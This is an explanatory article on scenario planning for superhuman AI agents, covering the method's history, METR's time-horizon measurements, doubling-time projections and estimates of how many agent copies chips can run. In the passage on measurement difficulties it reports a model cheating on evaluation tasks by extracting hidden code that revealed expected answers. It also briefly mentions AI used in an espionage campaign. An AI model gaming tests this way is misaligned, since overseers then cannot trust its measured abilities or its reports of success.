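# Scenario planning for superhuman AI agents

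## Scenarios, forecasts and the kind of AI agent in question

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for an uncertain future by describing several courses that events could take and checking how a policy or strategy would fare in each. American military analysts developed the method after the Second World War, the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s, and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). The scenarios discussed here reach up to ten years ahead and concern AI agents, which are AI systems that take many steps with software tools towards a goal, with little human help. The agents in these scenarios plan over long periods, learn continuously, act on the internet and outperform people at most work done on a computer.

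Nobody knows whether or when superhuman AI agents will exist, but ministries and companies have to make decisions about training, security and regulation now. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five scenarios for the world in 2030 to inform those decisions. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group, follows one course of events in detail.

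### Scenario, forecast, projection and plan

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. Planners write scenarios to test plans and need not think them likely. One scenario might be that by 2030 agents can do most of what a remote employee does, but employers keep a person in charge of each task because they are legally liable for mistakes.

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with a probability or a range, such as a 60% chance that agents will handle most customer-service emails in Britain by the end of 2029. A projection is a calculation of what follows from an assumption. For example, if the length of the software tasks that agents can finish doubles every seven months, it will grow eightfold in 21 months. A plan sets out what somebody intends to do. A tax authority might plan to test its identity checks against the newest agents every quarter.

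The arithmetic of the projection in that example is correct whatever agents turn out to do. The projection becomes a forecast only when somebody adds that the doubling will continue, and readers of charts about AI easily assume this without noticing.

Authors differ a good deal in how they use the words "scenario" and "forecast." Based on practitioners' usage, the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* identifies four features that scenarios tend to have: they cover many aspects of the future at once, leave out much of the detail, usually come in groups, and are presented with less confidence than forecasts. Even though a scenario is not a prediction, it has to be likely enough to justify the time that busy people spend on it.

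### Deep uncertainty

If experts agreed on the odds, a policymaker could weigh each outcome by its probability and choose the policy with the best expected result. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. The research institute RAND writes in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* that people disagree about how the main forces in a system affect each other, what probabilities to give the important quantities, and how to value the results.

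People disagree about how AI agents will develop, how likely different outcomes are, and which outcomes are acceptable. Researchers dispute whether agents that help with AI research will speed up progress sharply or soon run short of computing power. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* drew on interviews in 2023 with more than 50 experts, whose dates for the first human-level general system ranged from 2025 to 2070, though some answered "never". People also differ over how much unemployment they would accept for faster growth.

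The Government Office for Science goes further, saying that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve uncertainty of this kind. That seems too strong for AI agents, since each new measurement of their abilities rules out some of the slower or faster paths. But a minister can learn little from these measurements about how employers, courts or rival states will respond. The UK government paper similarly criticises quantitative forecasts of AI because they may leave out law, organisational culture, public acceptance and the effects of combining several AI systems.

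### Where scenario planning came from

In film and theatre, a scenario is a brief sketch of plot and characters. Analysts at RAND borrowed the word in the 1940s and 1950s for exercises in which participants responded to an imagined international crisis. The magazine *strategy+business* traces the method to one of these analysts, Herman Kahn, who in the late 1940s began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Kahn had almost no history of nuclear war to learn from. One use of the method, according to *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967), is to supply invented case histories that partly make up for a shortage of real ones.

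Kahn defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. He denied that scenarios were predictions. He wanted to correct "carry-over" thinking, the habit of picturing the future as a continuation of the present even when everyone accepts that it will be different. He valued plausibility but warned against considering only the most probable or conventional cases, because history often takes turns that would have seemed implausible beforehand.

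Shell turned to scenario planning after becoming disappointed with forecasts. In 1965 the company introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer system for planning its whole chain of activity six years ahead. Pierre Wack, who directed Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981, recalled in *Scenarios* (1985) that managers had unconsciously designed the system for a world of "more of the same". He argued that because forecasts are often right, people come to rely on them, and the forecasts then fail at the moment of a major change, when a company needs them most. In one of his examples, the median of five prominent forecasts from the summer of 1981 was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

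Shell's first scenarios did not work well either. The 1971 set had four: one without surprises, one in which oil states tripled their tax take, one with low economic growth and one with more coal and nuclear power. They were consistent and covered a wide range, but senior managers had no idea what to do with them. Wack concluded that his team had only put numbers on uncertainties that everybody could already see. The planners then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Iran, for instance, would soon be pumping oil faster than companies found it, so it would come to prefer higher prices to higher output.

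This led Wack to separate what is already settled from what is still uncertain. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, one can confidently predict that the water will reach the cities downstream within days. In an AI scenario, data centres now under construction are a little like that rain, but it is still uncertain what the agents trained in them will be able to do.

The oil embargo of 1973 made scenario planning's reputation. Wilkinson and Kupers, both formerly of Shell, report in *Living in the Futures* (2013) that the company's scenarios from 1971 and 1972 had sketched a shift of power to the oil-producing countries, and that by 1973 its planners considered business as usual implausible. In *Ghost in a Shell* (2020), the historian Jenny Andersson, who worked in the scenario archives, regards much of the later story as myth-making. Shell took up scenarios in 1967, when Wack and a colleague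 joined an exercise that Kahn led, because of pressure from the oil producers. A BP study from the same period also foresaw limits on supply. Shell passed its early scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from the producers' cartel. The episode is therefore weak evidence that scenarios foresee events, which Wilkinson and Kupers say was never their point. It is better evidence that scenarios can serve the interests of the people who write them, which applies to AI companies and campaigners as much as to oil firms.

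Since this period, the field has been divided between scenarios that describe a sequence of events and those that describe end states. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, credits Wack and Ian Wilson of General Electric with the change from Kahn's sequence of events to a set of alternative end states, regardless of the steps that lead there. The Government Office for Science mainly describes end states, while AI 2027 is a sequence in Kahn's sense.

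### The agent and its parts

An agent that plans over weeks or months can take a goal such as "move this firm's accounts to the new system by March", break it into steps, notice when one has failed and revise the rest. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios the Centre for Future Generations finished in April 2025, sets a lower bar for economically useful agents, which must reliably perform well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs. Longer tasks are much harder because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, an agent gets through 100 steps without error about 37% of the time, and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. An agent that works for a month therefore has to be good at finding and repairing its own mistakes.

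Continual learning is an AI agent's ability to gain and keep new skills and knowledge while in use, without needing a new model. A new employee learns this way, finding out within a few months which customers pay late and which manager wants to see a draft. An agent without this ability starts each job with roughly the skills it had at release, plus whatever notes it can look up.

Acting on the internet means using websites and online services as a person would, which includes sending email, opening accounts, paying for things, and renting servers to run code. These actions affect people who never chose to deal with an AI system.

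The last part of the description is that the agent outperforms people at most computer-based tasks, meaning tasks a person could do entirely through a computer, as a remote worker does. This excludes the hands-on work of nursing and plumbing but includes the related paperwork.

All of this concerns what an agent can do, which is separate from what it is allowed to do. The Government Office for Science distinguishes agency, the ability to carry out a series of steps towards a goal, from autonomy, the ability to operate without direct human oversight. An employer may well require an agent that could work alone for a month to stop every hour for approval.

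### "Superhuman" and "most tasks"

An agent can be superhuman by being faster, cheaper, more numerous or more accurate than people, or by doing what no person can, and it may have only some of these advantages. An agent that writes reports no better than an average clerk, but finishes each in a minute for a few pence and runs as ten thousand copies, would change an office far more than a flawless chess program would. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at its one task, but the Government Office for Science likens it to an expert system for proteins and warns that its approach does not simply transfer to sciences with less data.

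What counts as superhuman also depends on which humans the agent is compared with. Saying that an agent drafts contracts better than the average person is a much weaker claim than saying it drafts them better than a good lawyer. It is hard to test a plan against a scenario that leaves the comparison open.

Being able to do most tasks is a weaker standard than being able to do all of them, and the remaining tasks can matter more than their number suggests. If agents do everything in a research laboratory except decide which experiments are worth running, the laboratory can work only as fast as people make those decisions. The Government Office for Science distinguishes the two standards in its three capability paths. In the middle path, AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks, while in the fastest it outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

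Outperforming people at most tasks is also different from being able to take over most jobs. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks. If agents outperform people at nine of the tasks in each job, they lead on 90% of tasks but cannot fully take over any job. If the tasks they lead on instead make up all the work in nine out of ten jobs, the same 90% lets them take over 90% of jobs. Workers could still lose their jobs in the first case, because one person could do the remaining task from ten former jobs, unless demand for the work grows. Many jobs are also largely physical, so agents that mastered every computer-based task would still be unable to do much of the work in them.

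### What public agents can do in December 2026

Public agents already fit part of the description. In 2023 the UK government noted that AutoGPT, an early agent, frequently got stuck in a loop. By February 2026 the best agents had a time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that they completed about half of the software tasks that take a human expert that long. The Government Office for Science takes this figure from METR, an evaluation group that updates its measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Stronger models have followed. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic describes its newest public model as its most capable for technical work, with a new high in coding, finance and the sciences. The public versions also have built-in limits. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which can break into software that people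 had believed secure, together with a safeguarded version for general use. So agents can plan over a working day or more, at least in software, and they beat experts in some fields where a computer can check the answer. They also act on the internet, sometimes for criminals and spies. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, AI did 80–90% of the work. Continual learning is the least complete part. Agents can store and search notes, but lasting changes to a model's skills still come mostly from periodic retraining, which can make it lose things it had learned.

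### Why the threshold called AGI is a poor guide

Several leading companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on it, partly because the term has no precise, agreed definition. The glossary in the office's own document defines AGI as human-level performance or better across *most* cognitive tasks, while the annex on capabilities cites a definition by Morris and colleagues that requires *any* cognitive task a person can do. The office's middle path for 2030 arguably already contains AGI as the glossary defines it, but only the fastest path comes close to meeting the definition in the annex.

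A second reason, which would hold even if everyone agreed on the wording, is that AI abilities develop unevenly. The office expects systems to approach human level in some strategically important fields within a few years, before they do in others. The UK government made the argument more fully in a 2023 paper, saying that risks and benefits depend on what a model can do and how people use it, rather than on how many kinds of task it can do as well as humans. An agent that hacks better than any person but cannot run a meeting would not qualify as AGI, but it would still be dangerous. The government also noted that many of the experts who say AGI is imminent have a commercial interest in it, and that people will probably dispute whether any given system qualifies.

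Breadth matters for some questions. Whether progress accelerates sharply, for example, may depend on whether agents can do *every* part of AI research. Researchers can test for this without settling what general intelligence is, because it involves only one kind of work. A health ministry can likewise tie its precautions to specific abilities, such as breaking into hospital software without human help, and act when tests show that agents have them.

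## Measuring and projecting how long a task agents can complete

Most tests of AI systems stop being useful within a few years. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from astronomy to law, came out in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, which is about as high as a model can get without cheating, because roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Lee (2026) uses this history to explain the appeal of METR's approach in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. A percentage on MMLU has no clear relation to a percentage on the harder test that replaces it. METR instead scores agents by how long the tasks they can complete take people, so a system from 2019 and one from 2026 can go on the same chart.

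METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains this choice of unit. Agents often had the skill for each step but struggled to string many steps together, and the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

### From timed experts to a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks of very different lengths. The version in use for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. One that takes about eight hours is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. The longest take about 30 hours.

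METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

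Next, the agent attempts every task several times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or fail, and reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. In its simplest form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability that the agent succeeds and t is the time the task takes a human expert. The fitting procedure chooses h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h / 4^(1/β).

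OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes on METR's original suite. These two horizons imply a β of about 0.83. On the resulting curve, GPT-5 has a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 99% horizon on the curve is roughly half a minute, but METR does not publish horizons at that level. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

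### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours. The most common misreading is that the agent can run by itself for two hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

An agent that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks tends to pass some of them every time and fail others every time. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian see the same pattern across 26 AI systems: 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. A second try at a failed task will therefore often fail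 too.

The people METR compares agents with are closer to new hires or freelancers than to established employees. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, whereas an accountant with ten years at a firm knows things that nobody has written down. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can do a professional's daily work, let alone a whole job.

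A project can also take many hours without being a long task in METR's sense. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people (or copies of an agent) could divide up the problems. Debugging a complicated system over several days is a long task, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to somebody who knows what has already been tried. Agents with quite short horizons could therefore still take over very large projects that split up easily.

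### The agents outgrow the tasks

METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports the new estimates, some of which changed a lot even though the agents had not. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only five of the 31.

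A month later the suite was again too easy. The 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. To find the upper limit of an agent's ability, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, and few were left. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 hours or 20. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who also works at METR, did not take the specific number literally either. In May 2026 METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

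Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to attempt such a task.

Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat. It detected these more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success makes the estimated horizon too long, but counting it as a failure may overlook that the model could have completed the task without cheating.

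In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite has more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes the first figure from the news site The Information. Both figures apply to work that a computer can check, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that agents still lag on tasks that call for judgment.

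### Which doubling time?

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting each leading model's time horizon against its release date and drawing a straight line through the points. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same height, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

The estimated doubling time depends a good deal on the trend's start date. In the January 2026 estimates, it was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The older task suite gave the same 196 days since 2019 but 165 and 109 days for the two shorter periods, so the change of tasks alone made recent progress look faster. People usually quote the long-run figure as seven months, though 196 days is closer to six and a half. The newer figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days.

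Task length grows a little over threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

Some evidence suggests that the acceleration is real, at least for software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three other measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have focused on these subjects, where automatic checking makes it easy to train models by trial and error, and Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The reported working week also fits the faster pace better. Going from 137 minutes to 40 hours takes 4.1 doublings, and about 15 months passed between GPT-5's release and the November update, or one doubling every 3.7 months. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

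For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fit the data much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which accelerates until it becomes infinite. METR has not fitted an S-shaped curve because, until growth starts to level off, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The exponential trend therefore describes the past data well, but those data contain very little information about when the trend will end.

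### The OECD's four projections

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's measurements in four projections, one for each of its scenarios for 2030. It gives the rules for these projections in words, but they are easier to compare as formulas, where d is the time the first doubling takes and n is the number of doublings needed.

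If the next doubling in task length takes time d and the pace holds, n doublings take nd. If each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, n doublings take d(1.3^n − 1)/0.3. If each takes 10% less time than the last, they take 10d(1 − 0.9^n). In the stalled case, task length doubles once more and then stops growing.

Going from GPT-5's 137 minutes to a task that takes a person a working month (about 10,000 minutes) would be a 73-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings.

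| Projection | Time for n doublings | Months to a working month if d = 7 | Months if d = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | d, then no further growth | never | never |
| Progress slows | d(1.3^n − 1)/0.3 | 95 | 49 |
| Progress continues | nd | 43 | 22 |
| Progress accelerates | 10d(1 − 0.9^n) | 34 | 17 |

Counted from August 2025, the dates in the seven-month column are roughly mid-2033, March 2029 and mid-2028. A steady doubling time of 3.6 months gives June 2027. The stalled projection has a ceiling of 274 minutes, which the best agents had already passed by the time the OECD published the projection.

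The first doubling time, d, matters about as much as the choice of scenario. If d is 3.6 months and each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, an agent reaches tasks of one working month in 49 months. That is only half a year later than an agent whose doubling time stays at seven months. A planner who picks the "slow" scenario without checking d may therefore end up with a projection that isn't slow.

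All these dates are for 50% success. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 26 minutes, so an agent that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time is another 2.4 doublings away. At a steady seven months per doubling, that adds 17 months.

### The accelerating formula runs to infinity

In the formula for accelerating progress, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time stays below 10d. If d is seven months, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. The fiftieth doubling would take little more than a day. After 69.6 months, when that doubling is complete, an agent could complete tasks that take a person about 290 billion years.

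An infinite time horizon is a coherent idea. An agent that always found and repaired its own mistakes might have the same chance of success on a ten-year task as on a one-year task, so its success curve would never fall to 50%. But the formula cannot predict when this would happen, because the 70 months is just the first doubling time divided by the 10% reduction in each doubling time. A 3% reduction would give 233 months, and a 30% reduction would give 23.

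Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the 10% is "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that their accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each were 3% faster. They do not extrapolate beyond one-month tasks, where they assume the measure breaks down. The formula is reasonable for the first few doublings, but after that the result depends almost entirely on the assumed percentage, which no one has measured.

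### Two traps in the OECD figures

The OECD counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which is a full calendar month, including nights and weekends. METR counts only the time that people spend working, so a task of 43,830 minutes would keep one person busy for over four months. If the 50% horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach 43,830 minutes after 58 months, in the middle of 2030. It will reach a working month 15 months earlier.

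The OECD paper gives two figures for GPT-5's 50% horizon, 217 minutes in the text and 137 minutes in a table a page or two later. The table is correct. METR's figure was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the 217 probably came from dropping the colon in 2:17. The error is easy to miss because, by coincidence, METR's larger task suite later put GPT-5 at 214 minutes. Starting from 217 instead of 137 makes every date on the path with a steady seven-month doubling time four to five months earlier.

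### Horizons in other kinds of work

Nearly everything so far concerns software. The OECD paper also has a table, drawn from METR's 2025 research, that gives a 50% horizon and a doubling time for each of seven domains. The last column below adds how long each domain would take to reach an eight-hour horizon if its doubling time stayed the same.

| Domain (test) | 50% horizon in 2025, minutes | Doubling time, months | Months to an eight-hour task |
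|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 741 | 2.5 | already there |
| Software engineering (METR) | 137 | 7 | 13 |
| Competition mathematics (Mock AIME) | 119 | 2.9 | 6 |
| Driving (Tesla FSD) | 93 | 20 | 47 |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 2.5 | 5 | 38 |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 1.8 | 4 | 32 |
| Simulated robotics (RLBench) | 1.8 | 6 | 48 |

In 2025, an agent that could do two hours of an engineer's programming could do only about two minutes of clicking through menus and filling in forms, a gap of a factor of about 75. A "time horizon of two hours" in a scenario therefore shouldn't be taken to apply to office work in general. But the horizon for computer use was doubling faster than the one for software, and domains that start far behind may not stay there. The figures outside software are also based on less data.

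If OSWorld's four-month doubling time had held until November 2026, its horizon would be about half an hour. That is a projection, and the closest recent evidence comes from more general office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six current models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of general capability.

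AI companies have also begun to publish data on their own staff's use of agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons expected from METR's trend. For the same models at 80% success, the trend-based estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam's figures imply that agents reliably complete tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

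A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grow at the same rate as METR's, they are behind by about one and a half years at the recent pace, or three at the older one. METR's study of other domains supports this to some extent, as it found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend would predict. But that is only four months of data from one company. Some of the tasks employees set may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and the estimates on the other side of the comparison are themselves extrapolations from Epoch's index. Still, whether the gap is widening matters more for scenarios of office automation than any of the statistical disputes about METR's chart.

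### What survives the statistical criticism

Some of the criticism comes from METR itself. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling mistake that had made the 50% horizons of recent models up to 20% too long, then tried other reasonable ways of making the estimates. Using different curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from almost 12 hours to just over 7, though the estimates for other models changed much less.

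The logistic curve also makes a top model's 50% horizon depend partly on how often it fails easy tasks. METR changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success in Opus 4.6's results. Although this can only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks make the curve shallow, and a shallow curve stays above 50% for longer. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply, which also nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

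Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that task difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They let the data determine the shape of the relationship and found that it is mostly close to linear but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task is hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look identical on METR's chart. Their curves predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's, mostly for mid-range systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same results.

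They do not challenge the exponential trend. They found that, after rescaling, METR's published horizons match their own estimates of underlying ability almost perfectly, and better than their own corrected horizons do. The chart may therefore be a good record of progress in software even where its labels in minutes are somewhat wrong. Their worry is about future projections, because nobody knows the shape of the relationship beyond 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch between, say, a week and a month, agents could cross it quickly without becoming much more capable. If that stretch is steep, their measured horizons would barely grow even as they became more capable.

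Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. Without such units, he argues, nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. The finding about the flat stretch is an example of this problem. But many uses of the time horizon do not need equal units. A bank that wants to know when agents will be able to do a three-day programming job can use the chart without deciding how much "better" such an agent is than today's. The bank does need the time a job takes humans to predict whether agents will succeed at it. Human time predicts success well for METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite other research that found only a weak relationship for video understanding and for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

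The human times are another weak point. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation.

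The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change it. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is also doubled, and the whole line moves up without getting steeper. The projected date for reaching a given horizon then moves by only one doubling time. The factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, which shifts the projected date for month-long tasks by about four months at the recent pace and eight at the older one. Choosing between those two paces moved the same date by 21 months.

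Only errors that grow or shrink with the length of the task can distort the trend. METR suspects one such error. Extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, and the best agents' horizons are overestimated. METR's best guess is that a correction would shorten those horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out anything from 0% to 60%. ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias in the opposite direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary expert would need, and agents would be improving faster than the chart shows. He has asked METR for more data on who did which task, which he needs to test for this bias.

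## Speed, number of copies and learning on the job

A time horizon describes what one agent can do. But a company that has trained a model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, so a scenario also needs figures for how fast each copy works, how many copies there are, and how much they learn from their work. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, was an early attempt to estimate all three for a hypothetical language model of 2030. Some of his figures are already out of date, but scenario writers can still use his method, with one correction.

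### How fast one copy works

Steinhardt estimated that humans think at 380 words a minute. In April 2023, GPT-4 generated 370 words a minute and the smaller GPT-3.5-turbo generated 1,200. Steinhardt expected bigger models to run more slowly and better chips to speed them up, but was unsure which effect would be larger. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a 50% chance that models would run at between half and 20 times human speed.

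The human figure is the less certain part of this comparison. People think in clipped phrases, at 380 words a minute. If those thoughts were spelled out in full sentences, the rate would be about 4,200 words a minute, and a model that Steinhardt counts as five times faster than a person would be less than half as fast. He chose the lower figure because it is close to how fast people read and listen.

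A model's speed can also change over time. According to a reader's comment under the essay, one version of GPT-4 ran at about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after release and about 1,200 later.

A company can also make each copy faster by giving up some total output. Splitting each calculation among more chips can speed a model up by a factor of k² while reducing total output by a factor of k. If k is 5, a model running at five times human speed would run at 125 times human speed, and the chips would produce a fifth as much text overall. At that speed, the model would do a human working day's thinking in about four minutes.

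### How many copies the chips can run

Steinhardt estimated the number of copies from the amount of computing used in training, since a company can use the chips that trained a model to run it afterwards. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations, and generating one token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same amount of computing would generate about 900 billion tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, that is about 3,400 years of non-stop thinking.

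For 2030, Steinhardt assumed 33,000 times as much training computing. Under the scaling rule he used, the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training computing. The amount of thinking the model could do with that same computing therefore also grows with the square root, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was four times larger than it should have been, which adds another factor of four and gives 2.5 million years of thinking. Steinhardt lowered this to 1.8 million because companies might run short of training data. If the training run lasts 1.2 years, its chips can run 1.5 million copies at human speed.

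Steinhardt then says that copies working at five times human speed could finish the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. This needs correcting, because the work takes a fixed amount of computing, equal to what the company's chips did in 1.2 years of training. Finishing it in 2.4 months would take six times as many chips. Steinhardt also imagines 360,000 agents each doing a year's work in three days, at 125 times human speed, which would take about 150 times as many chips as training did. He thought a company might find ten times its training chips if it had a strong reason to. That would be enough to finish the work in 2.4 months, but not to run the 360,000 faster agents. With the training chips alone, the company could run 300,000 copies at five times human speed, or 2,400 copies at 125 times.

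### Turning tokens into workers

The general calculation has two steps:

copies = total generating capacity / capacity that one copy uses

labour = copies × relative speed × hours worked

Relative speed here means how much human work a copy does in an hour. If a company's chips generate 60 million tokens a minute and each copy uses 3,000, the company can run 20,000 copies at once. If each copy runs all day and does in one hour what an employee does in two, together they do 960,000 human-hours of work a day, as much as 120,000 people on eight-hour shifts.

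If a copy becomes twice as fast by using twice as many tokens a minute, the company can run only half as many copies, and total labour stays the same. So the most important number is how many tokens it takes to replace an hour of human work, and estimates of it vary enormously.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimated from OpenAI's chips and usage statistics that the company's models generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks at a rate of about 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined median was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

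The figure of 7 million workers covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it does not mean that AI could replace 7 million employees. Still, OpenAI's capacity had already passed Steinhardt's forecast for 2030. He forecast 1.5 million copies working at human speed, while 19 trillion tokens a day would run about 26 million at the speed he assumed. He had counted only the chips from a single training run and called his forecast somewhat conservative.

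Google's outside customers used nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 46 trillion a day. The table converts this traffic into the equivalent number of people working eight-hour days. The third row uses a personal website's estimate of 57.6 million tokens per AI worker for a 160-hour month (*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, 2026).

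| Basis for the conversion | Tokens per hour of human work | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 30,000 | 192 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, low end | 100,000 | 58 million |
| Personal website's estimate | 360,000 | 16 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, high end | 1,000,000 | 6 million |

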